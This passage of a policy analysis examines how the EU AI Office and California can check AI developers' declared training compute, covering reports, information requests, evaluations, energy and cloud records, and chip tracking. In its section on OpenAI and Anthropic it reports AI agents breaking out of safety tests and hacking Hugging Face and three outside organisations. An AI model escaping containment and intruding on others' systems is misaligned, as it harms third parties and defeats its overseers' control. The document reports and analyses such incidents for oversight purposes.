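The AI Office should have the report by the day of release. If the Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the justification and a few other parts first and the rest up to 15 business days later. Companies update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the original justification, it must update the report before releasing the changed model.

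CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. The chapter is also easier to test than the documentation form, because an official can read the sample outputs to see whether they support the scores, ask for a larger sample, or rerun the test on the model. The right to a larger sample is important because the company chooses the first five samples and the official has to trust that the choice was random. A company can also arrange for its outside evaluators to send information about their access and resources straight to the AI Office.

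Under the safety chapter, those evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, but the company still selects them and decides what to give them. A good report from them can show that a model performed a dangerous task, or failed at it under the conditions they tried, but not that it would fail under all conditions.

The model report does little to help officials check the compute figure, which isn't among its required contents. It could still provide indirect evidence. If the company schedules interim tests at set amounts of training compute, the dated results would show how far a run had progressed. Officials could also compare the six-month plan with later releases. But a company that has understated its compute to stay below 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to write a model report.

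The public sees even less, because signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. A reader might notice that a summary contradicts the company's other statements, but couldn't check the summary against the full report.

### California's published documents

California relies more on publication. Under SB 53, the framework and the report on each new model are both public. The basic report gives the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Large developers also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

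A company may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Anyone can confirm the languages and the release date, which are also the facts a company is least likely to misstate. The risk summaries are harder to check because the public doesn't have the tests or results behind them. But readers can compare a company's framework with its report. If the framework promises that outside evaluators will test every new model and the report doesn't mention any, the company has either broken its promise or written an incomplete report.

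The EU and Californian documents overlap enough for one framework to serve both. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, is written for an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the EU safety chapter, and secondarily on SB 53 and existing company policies. If a company's EU and Californian documents are both public, the overlap also lets readers compare them and find discrepancies.

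### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides the fullest measurements of public disclosure. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information that a company either discloses or doesn't. The average score was 40, compared with 58 in the 2024 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

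Training compute was among the subjects companies were most secretive about, along with training data and the use and effects of released models. Because companies rarely publish their compute, outside researchers have few figures to check their own estimates against, and a regulator can't count on those researchers to find a false figure.

The fall of 18 points overstates the decline at any one company. The 2025 edition used new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the averages don't compare the same companies on the same questions. The edition also came out before the Commission could fine anyone. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote it and was vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code's transparency chapter, which may explain why the edition and the chapter cover similar subjects.

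The Index covers only what is public, so a company with a low score may still have good documentation for the AI Office. The Index gives points for disclosure, so a company could earn the point for training compute even if the figure it published was false.

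## What the EU regulator can demand beyond the documents

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and its AI Office carries out most of the enforcement. The Office can demand information from a provider and run its own evaluations of the provider's model. The Commission can then order changes or take the model off the EU market. Requests for information could produce good evidence about training compute, but evaluations can't produce much because a finished model contains no count of the operations used to train it.

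Until August the Commission could get access to models only if their developers agreed. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered it access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May 2026, but the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

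### Requests for information

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission ask a provider for its technical documentation and for any further information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must include a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq. The Commission can also fine a provider that ignores a request.

The power to request information is the most useful one for checking training compute. The standard documentation form has no field for utilisation, but officials can ask for it. In the invented case, the developer declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then trained the model further at a second cloud company. Officials could ask how many tokens the model processed in total and which companies supplied computing for it, including after the first run. A developer that had forgotten the second run would discover its mistake, while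 a dishonest developer would have to name the second company or lie, and the Commission could fine it for the lie alone.

The answers still come from the provider. Article 91 covers providers of models, so a cloud company that only rents out chips has no duty to reply. Officials can ask the developer for its invoices, but the developer chooses which ones to send. Officials also need some reason to question a company that never notified them. A company that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office. According to Mondaq, a complaint could lead to a request for information, but customers rarely know anything about the provider's compute use.

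### Evaluating the model

If the answers aren't sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how. The Commission must specify what access it wants and by when. It can ask for everything the provider's own employees can access, and the provider must not impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the provider can't learn the test questions and prepare its model for them.

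| Access to | What it shows about training compute | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The model through an interface | How well the model performs, which is only a loose guide to compute | All the inputs to the calculation |
| The model's parameters | How many there are, and how many are active | The number of training tokens |
| Source code | Possibly the settings of the training program | Whether the developer used those settings, and how often it ran the program |
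| The hosting infrastructure | Which chips run the finished model | Which chips trained it, and for how long |

Suppose the model in the invented case has 100 billion active parameters. An expert with access to the parameters can confirm this, and can then work out that training took about 6 × 10^11 operations per token. The model would therefore have reached the systemic-risk threshold at:

10^25 FLOP ÷ (6 × 10^11 FLOP per token) ≈ 16.7 trillion tokens

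The developer says it trained the model on 15 trillion tokens. If it had used 16.7 trillion, the model would have the same number of parameters and the same file size. It might perform slightly better, but cleaner data could easily make as much difference.

The training program might fill this gap. If it processes 16 million tokens per step for 937,500 steps, the total is 15 trillion tokens. But the developer supplies the program and could have run it again with other settings, so a log of the actual training would be better evidence. Experts could argue that they are entitled to the log because the developer's employees can open it, and the developer could reply that the regulation gives access to the model and not to its history. Officials could avoid this dispute by requesting the log under Article 91.

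When the Commission picks independent experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. This guards against bias, but it counts against the outside evaluators companies already hire to test their models, who are among the best qualified for the job. The Commission must normally choose experts through an open call, although it can appoint members of its scientific panel directly.

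### Corrective measures and market restrictions

Under Article 93 the Commission can require a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk, powers that Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists alongside fines. In serious cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU. It could, for example, order a provider to correct a false compute figure, but it would first have to show that the figure was false, and the order wouldn't produce new evidence about the training run.

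A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. For instance, a provider might promise to keep its training logs for later runs in an agreed form, so that officials could compare its next declaration with them.

The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it must make a prima facie finding (one that looks correct on first examination) that the provider broke the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. An understated compute figure doesn't create such a risk by itself, so officials would probably need evidence that the model was dangerous.

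### Whether officials can inspect the premises

The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment of the Act, added much stronger investigative powers in Article 75a. Under the text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* page, AI Office officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms during an inspection. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. The Office can also order a company to retain documents.

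This power would be very useful for checking how much compute a company used. Officials could look for the original training logs, or for any messages explaining why the company had relabelled part of its synthetic data as a failed experiment.

But Article 75a covers AI systems, the products that companies build on models, such as chatbots. The AI Office can use it only for the systems it supervises under Article 75(1). These are mainly systems built on a model from the same company or group, and systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The recitals of the amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), confirm this reading by placing the supervision of models under Article 88 and explaining the new powers as a way to supervise systems. The AI Office therefore can't use Article 75a to inspect a company simply because it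 doubts a model's training compute.

This limit is less clear for a company that sells a chatbot built on its own model, because it provides both. If officials found a training log while inspecting the company over the chatbot, they could try to use it in a case about the model. Article 75a lets them use such material only for the purposes of the Act, which include the rules on models. The company could object that officials may examine only records relevant to the system they are investigating, and the Court of Justice would have to decide. In any case, officials can enter only premises in the EU, so they couldn't inspect a data centre in Texas.

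### Time limits and the Commission's evidence

The implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, also limits how long the Commission has to impose a fine. According to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the limit is five years from the conduct, or from the day it ended if it was continuous or repeated. A request for information or for access to the model, or the opening of proceedings, restarts the five years. The Commission normally can't impose a fine more than ten years after the original starting date.

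Suppose a provider gives the Commission a false compute figure in an answer in September 2026. If the Commission takes no further step, it has until September 2031 to fine the provider for that answer. If it asks about the figure again in September 2030, the deadline moves to September 2035. A failure to notify may be easier to punish years later, because the Commission could argue that the breach continues until the provider notifies.

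Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider can't see the Commission's file until it receives these findings, so it must answer earlier requests without knowing what evidence officials already hold. This should make a false answer riskier. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information.

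The same rules could discourage outsiders, such as a cloud company with a customer's billing records, from volunteering documents to the Commission. Anyone who does so accepts that the accused provider may later get access to the documents. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see even the unredacted version, under confidentiality terms, although the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances.

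### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office used Article 91 for the first time within a month of getting the power. According to Mondaq, it sent two sets of requests. In one, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, testing by independent evaluators, and monitoring after release. In the other, it told more than 30 companies to supply summaries of their training content and explain how they comply with EU copyright law. These companies had not published a summary and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

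The Office probably sent the requests on 24 August. Mätzler, who represents model providers in the EU and so is well placed to know, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which was a Saturday. The Office may also have sent the two sets on different days.

Companies almost certainly had to answer the requests. Mondaq calls them legally binding, although according to Mätzler they were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 75a, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though any answer it gives must be correct. But that rule concerns AI systems. For models, the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't reply. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had also told a member of the European Parliament that requests for information would become mandatory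 in August 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

The Commission did not name the companies. Kurs' *More than 30 AI companies were covered* reports that the Commission confirmed contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity but didn't say whether they were among the 30 or more. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the recipients included Chinese companies. It also says the replies from the 30 or more companies covered safety and security, but Mondaq says that was the subject of the other set. Mondaq's description is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and explains why the Office chose those companies.

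Neither Mondaq nor Virkkunen mentions training compute among the subjects. Mätzler says the requests show that the Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. A provider would normally need to calculate its training compute to do that, but expecting providers to have done the calculation is very different from checking it.

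The Office's choice of companies also shows that some breaches are much easier to find than others. Anyone can check whether a company has published a training-content summary. But if a company fails to notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission doesn't know that a notice was due.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and models not yet on sale

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of safety tests at two companies. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's models got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official said the Commission might follow up more formally.

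Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, had not independently verified the Euronews report. In a speech in Dublin the same day, Virkkunen confirmed that the Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but she didn't name the companies.

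Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover the incidents, because it exempts research and the companies were still testing. The Act's scope clause gives them some support. It covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market or puts it into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A model doesn't seem to be placed on the market when it breaks into another company's servers.

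The Commission's answer is a compromise. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said it would not enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. Arab 48 reported that Virkkunen has also defended the Act by saying its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), an early account of the new powers, went further than the official and said the Commission could evaluate models before release.

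The dispute matters for compute reporting because a provider may have to notify the Commission before it starts training a model. That duty would make little sense if the Act applied to models only after their release. Lawyers who favour the narrow reading could reply that the duty applies only to a company that plans to sell the model in the EU. Under that reading, a developer could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, say that it was purely for research, and refuse to answer questions about the run. To challenge the refusal, the Commission would need evidence of the developer's plans for the model or of its existing use in a service.

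In Lisbon in November, Virkkunen said the companies had answered the first requests and the AI Office was analysing the replies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November the Office had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. The answer to the last question could narrow the legal dispute, since a company can't easily describe a model as unreleased if it was already on sale.

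Virkkunen said requests for information always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations. This suggests it had not yet opened formal proceedings against either company, although news reports in October had called its inquiries an investigation. She mentioned no completed evaluation, corrective measure or fine.

She also said that companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, companies don't always know what their agents are doing. A company is much more likely to know about a training run that occupies ten thousand chips for a month. But the press may be less likely to hear about such a run if it goes unreported, because there is no victim to complain.

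### Staff and expertise

By the middle of 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Those backgrounds suit an inquiry into escaped agents better than a dispute about how to count synthetic data. AP reported at the end of July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If the 140 doesn't already include them, the total is about 180.

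The Office has many duties besides supervising models, and the Digital Omnibus widened its responsibility for AI systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate, and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. That is about four times the current safety unit, which may not include everyone who works on models. If the median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 is right, a unit of 40 would have about four such models per staff member. A recital in the Omnibus says the Commission should give the Office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the ordinary EU budget.

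The scientific panel adds expertise that the Office may lack. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists compute measurement, model evaluation and cybersecurity among the fields of the panel's 60 members. The members serve two-year terms and most work at universities, so they can advise on a difficult calculation but can't examine every company's figures. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying AI systems, as its Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

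The panel can also issue an alert about a model by a simple majority, and the Commission can then request information, evaluate the model or designate it as a systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel can also seek information from a provider if at least a third of its members (20) agree. For a model just below the threshold, experts who thought its performance implausible for the declared compute could use this power to ask how the provider had calculated the figure.

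The panel's special meeting on 9 October 2026 was about loss of control and technical developments in monitoring models and in self-improving AI. With incidents like these to deal with, the Office is unlikely to prioritize a compute figure that nobody has questioned.

### Models released before August 2025

A provider may also answer a request by saying that its duties haven't started. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and this deadline can also cover a newer product built on an old pre-training run. Some of the 30 or more companies without training-content summaries may therefore not have been late.

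To test such a claim, officials need to know when the pre-training run took place and whether the current product comes from it. Dated training logs would be the best evidence, and they would also help show how much compute the run used. A provider that relies on the later deadline could therefore give the AI Office better compute records than one that simply notifies. But if the Office accepts a release date and a short explanation instead, it may not see those records before August 2027, more than two years after the run ended.

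## Checking declared figures and finding undeclared training runs

An official who doubts a declared compute figure can compare it with the provider's second estimate, energy records, cloud companies' bills and the model's test scores. All of these exist today, but the European Commission can't demand all of them. Such comparisons could reveal that a figure is several times too low, but probably not that it is 10% too low. If a provider hasn't declared a run, officials have no figure to check and must look for the companies and chips that could have carried it out.

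### Comparing the two estimates

The easiest check is to compare the two standard estimates of training compute. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, while Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance. They give no rule for gaps between two and ten, so an official would have to ask for the inputs and look for the cause.

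The table shows the gap that some errors would create between two otherwise matching estimates if a provider made them in only one.

| Error in one estimate | Gap | More than 2? | More than 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out 2 × 10^24 FLOP of later training on a model with 9 × 10^24 | 1.2 | No | No |
| Combining a 16-bit utilisation with an 8-bit peak speed | 2 | Borderline | No |
| Giving 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run of 4 × 10^25 | 4.4 | Yes | No |
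| Counting all of Trinity Large's parameters instead of the active ones | 31 | Yes | Yes |
| Counting a dataset once when the model processed it 164 times | 164 | Yes | Yes |

A tenfold limit on the gap between the two estimates therefore catches large mistakes in applying the formulas but misses a fourfold understatement. Even larger understatements can pass when the two methods legitimately give different results. If the correct hardware-based estimate is twice the parameter-based one, a provider could divide it by 20 before it fell to a tenth of the parameter-based estimate.

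A provider hiding a run above the threshold would normally have to understate both estimates, because an official would notice if either was above 10^25 FLOP. But Erben and colleagues also suggest averaging the two to decide a model's status, which could make one false estimate enough. If the true figure is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the provider could report it correctly in one estimate and give 3.2 × 10^24 in the other. The geometric mean would be 9.8 × 10^24, just below the threshold, and the estimates would differ by a factor of 9.4, just inside the limit. If the limit were a factor of two, the largest run a provider could hide this way would be about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. But some honest providers would probably fail the stricter test, because the gaps varied widely among the 23 models that Erben and colleagues examined.

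The comparison won't reveal a false declaration if the developer changes both estimates consistently. Suppose the developer in the invented case actually used its 10,000 chips for 58 days and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which makes 2 × 10^25 FLOP by either method. If it declares 26 days and 15 trillion tokens, both estimates fall to 9 × 10^24. They agree more closely than most honest pairs do, because the same people chose all the inputs. An official would need a record from somebody else, such as a bill for 58 days, to discover the lie.

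### Energy records

An official can also work out chip-hours from the site's electricity use. They divide the energy used by an overhead factor for cooling and other losses, then by the power that each chip and its share of the other computing equipment draw. Multiplying the chip-hours by the chips' peak speed and utilisation gives the compute.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the group estimates the computing power available to leading developers, gives suitable inputs. An H100 with its share of the equipment draws about 1.45 kilowatts, and a whole site uses 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as its computing equipment. Suppose a meter shows that the site in the invented case used 12 gigawatt-hours over the declared 26 days:

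12 GWh ÷ 1.7 ÷ 1.45 kW ≈ 4.9 million chip-hours

12 GWh ÷ 1.1 ÷ 1.45 kW ≈ 7.5 million chip-hours

The declared 10,000 chips running for 26 days come to 6.24 million chip-hours, which is within the range estimated from the meter reading, so the reading supports the declaration. At 40% utilisation, that range corresponds to 7 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the official also doubts the utilisation figure and allows for 20% to 60%, the range widens to between 3.5 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Energy records therefore can't show whether such a model is above or below the threshold.

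They are better at exposing a false number of days. A 58-day run at the same site would use about 27 gigawatt-hours, which implies at least 10.9 million chip-hours even with the highest overhead. The developer would have to explain the other 4.7 million chip-hours. The chips might have been serving customers or running experiments, but an official could ask for evidence of that work.

The check needs an energy figure that comes from a meter rather than from the provider's own compute figure, and that separates the run from everything else on the site. EU law already provides some independent data. According to Heim and colleagues, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have to report their energy performance, and 10,000 H100s would draw about 14.5 megawatts. But the reports cover a whole site for a year, so one month of training would be hard to pick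 out if the site has several customers, and sites outside the EU don't have to file them.

### Cloud companies' records

Cloud companies keep better records of chip-hours than a meter can provide. Heim and colleagues interviewed six of these companies and read the privacy policies of others to find out what data they collect.

| Record | Does the cloud company collect it? | Could a customer distort it? |
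|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Type of chips and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and network traffic of the cluster | Yes, for maintenance | To some extent, probably with slower training |
| How busy each chip is | Some companies do | To some extent, probably with slower training |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Not applicable |

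The cloud company can estimate compute from the bill alone by multiplying the number of chips, hours and peak speed by an assumed utilisation, but the estimate has the threefold uncertainty already described. If the company also records how busy each chip was, it can use measured utilisation instead. Heim and colleagues think this could be very accurate, although they give no error rate.

The computation estimated from a customer's hours is an upper limit on any single training run, because the customer may have divided the hours among several models or used some to run models for the public. Heim and colleagues suggest that developers tell the cloud company how they used the hours, so that it can check their explanation against its own readings. A developer that had trained five small models instead of one large one could show this without handing over any code.

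An upper limit can still help clear a company of suspicion. To reach 10^25 FLOP, a developer needs about 2.3 million H100-hours even if it uses 8-bit numbers and achieves 60% utilisation. If its bills from every cloud company add up to a million hours, it can't have crossed the threshold on rented H100s. The official would need to be sure that there were no other bills and that the company owned no chips.

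The Commission can't demand these records from a company that only rents out chips. Even with new legislation, the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or make arrangements with other governments, above all the United States, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to an estimate cited by Erben and colleagues. Erben and colleagues suggest encouraging providers to obtain records from their cloud companies voluntarily, as proof of compliance. An honest developer just below the threshold would have good reason to do this, but dishonest developers would decline, as would some honest ones that wanted to keep their spending private.

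According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI get their computing from their parent companies, so the same business keeps the records and declares the compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing. In 2026, OpenAI's main suppliers were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic used Amazon, Google, SpaceX and CoreWeave. An official checking one Anthropic model might therefore need records from four companies, three of which also develop AI models.

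### Working back from test scores

Erben and colleagues describe another check that needs no confidential information. Models trained with more compute generally get better test scores, so an official could test a model and roughly estimate its training compute from that of models with similar scores.

The official needs test results for the model and for a group of comparable models whose training compute is known. Anyone who can buy access to the model can legally collect its scores. Finding the comparison group is harder because few leading developers publish their training compute.

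Erben and colleagues give no accuracy figure, but changes in efficiency alone make the method very imprecise. If the compute needed for a given score halves every nine months, it falls to a quarter in 18 months. A new model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP should then score about as well as an 18-month-old model trained with 3.6 × 10^25. If an official compared it only with the older model, its developer would appear to have understated its compute fourfold even if the declared figure was correct. A developer that really had understated its compute fourfold could claim to have found more efficient training methods.

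The method could find much larger errors. Erben and colleagues suggest using it for spot checks on models that providers place clearly below the threshold. If a provider declares 10^24 FLOP but the model scores as well as recent ones trained with 5 × 10^25, the provider should explain the fiftyfold difference. Distillation from a stronger model might account for it, so the score would justify a request for information rather than a fine.

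### What outside researchers can estimate

Outside researchers face the same problem with closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters and often say little about training. When a developer doesn't report its compute, Epoch AI estimates it from public information and comparisons with typical training runs. It may have to guess the type of chip from the company and the year, and the number format from what was usual at the time. For a closed 2026 model whose developer has published no parameter count, token count or chip-hours, nearly every input is an assumption. Such an estimate may be good enough to place a model well above 10^25 FLOP, but not to contradict a provider that declares 9 × 10^24.

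Epoch AI has more evidence about each developer's total computing power. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It started from OpenAI's statement that its computing capacity was about 1.9 gigawatts, then worked out which chips the company was likely to have. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the two estimates were further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000.

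The evidence on Anthropic's computing capacity conflicts. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including rapid growth late in the year and cheaper chips. It also says the memo may be biased because OpenAI was describing a competitor.

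Outsiders can learn very little about individual models from these totals. At 40% utilisation, 1.74 million H100s would perform 10^25 FLOP in about four hours. In a year they could perform more than 2,000 times as much, so even an exact total would be consistent with almost any claim about one run. Outsiders also can't assume that most of the computing went into released models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* cites an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final training runs.

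Outside estimates are also based on models that researchers know about. Epoch AI warns that its projections of how many models exceed a threshold are likely to be too low once the most advanced models are well above that threshold, partly because developers are less likely to document smaller models publicly.

### Looking beyond the declarations

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that checking declarations isn't enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had regularly inspected the material and sites that Iraq declared, and had found no diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at a site the IAEA was already visiting. The agency's inspections had concentrated on declared material, so they had little chance of finding anything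 else. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which states supply much more information and inspectors can visit more places and take environmental samples. AI regulators would have a harder search in one respect, because enriching uranium leaves particles that a swab can pick up years later, whereas the chips used for a training run are put to other work when it ends.

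### Identifying large customers

A regulator looking for undeclared runs could begin with the companies able to carry one out. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing, much as banks must identify their clients. The cloud company would find out who ultimately owns the customer and what the customer wants the chips for. As Ansari describes the scheme, the cloud company would also add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at code or data.

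At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million H100-hours. In the original version of the invented case, the first cloud company would have counted 6.24 million, or 90% of that, and probably raised a warning. The second company, where the developer did its extra training, would have counted only 1.4 million. Neither would have seen the total of 7.6 million, which is above the threshold. To catch cases like this, Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies share information about customers who buy from several of them. Reporting each customer's total to the regulator instead would serve the same purpose without telling competitors about each other's customers.

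The scheme would involve few cloud companies, and few of their customers rent enough chips to fall under it. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), most data centres outside China that can train large models belong to a few cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Since customers can falsify many of their personal details, Heim and colleagues suggest using the stricter checks that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners.

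The EU already requires banks to make such checks to prevent money laundering, so the idea would be familiar to European lawmakers. But the rule would have to reach data centres abroad, as with billing records. It would also only identify companies that could have trained a large model, and officials would still have to find out which of them did. The checks would miss companies that train on their own chips, because those companies aren't customers of a computing provider. Heim and colleagues therefore want the same duties to apply to companies that use their computing internally.

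### Counting clusters and chips

To include those companies, Erben and colleagues suggest keeping a map of large computing clusters and their owners. Some of this information is already public. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. The regulator could get the rest by requiring owners to report their clusters, as the revoked US order did, and requiring chip sellers to report large sales.

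The American limit, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, would be far too high for the EU threshold, because 10,000 H100s can reach that threshold in about a month. A European register would have to include clusters a tenth the size of the American limit, and smaller ones to catch longer runs.

A search for undeclared training runs would have to look well beyond the famous developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

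In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend both tracking chips and searching for hidden data centres, but they think tracking chips would be more reliable. Few companies make advanced chips, so a regulator can follow the chips from the factory. A hidden data centre may be hard to find, and there may be no single large building to look for, because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. They describe a simple version of chip tracking in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave.

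The records would have to be nearly complete. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025. If the regulator lost track of 1% of them, the missing 130,000 could fill 13 clusters like the one in the invented case. The records would also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, chips sold in the past year make up roughly 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold.

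A regulator that knows where the chips are can account for their time. Suppose a site has 20,000 H100s, which provide 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its owner can show what it did with 12 million of them. The remaining 2.4 million are too few for a run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. But if 2.4 million go unexplained every month, the total reaches 7.2 million after three months, which is enough, so the regulator would have to keep a running total. It would also need to check the owner's account of the 12 million hours, for example by repeating part of the work.

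Satellite images could help find sites missing from the register. Baker and colleagues regard them as a less robust supplement to other methods, and Sastry and colleagues warn that the images alone may not show whether a site is being used for AI. Erben and colleagues would keep satellite surveillance and other intrusive monitoring as a last resort for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud.

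### Telling training from other work

A regulator or cloud company that finds a large cluster still has to work out whether the chips are training a model. A workload classifier is software that uses readings such as power use, memory use and network traffic to sort computing jobs by type. The best-known result is 95% accuracy on data from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing system whose users weren't trying to hide anything.

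The 95% that Ansari reports as accuracy in identifying AI training seems to measure how well software could tell different kinds of AI model apart. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes a set of 3,430 jobs that were all deep learning, the family of methods behind today's AI models. The figure is therefore little help in estimating how often the software would mistake a climate simulation for training.

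Researchers have since tested that distinction directly. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested a classifier that uses readings Nvidia chips already provide once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, it identified 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other jobs. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a sensor on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 to separate training from other AI work and from non-AI work, with 97% accuracy on models its classifier had not seen.

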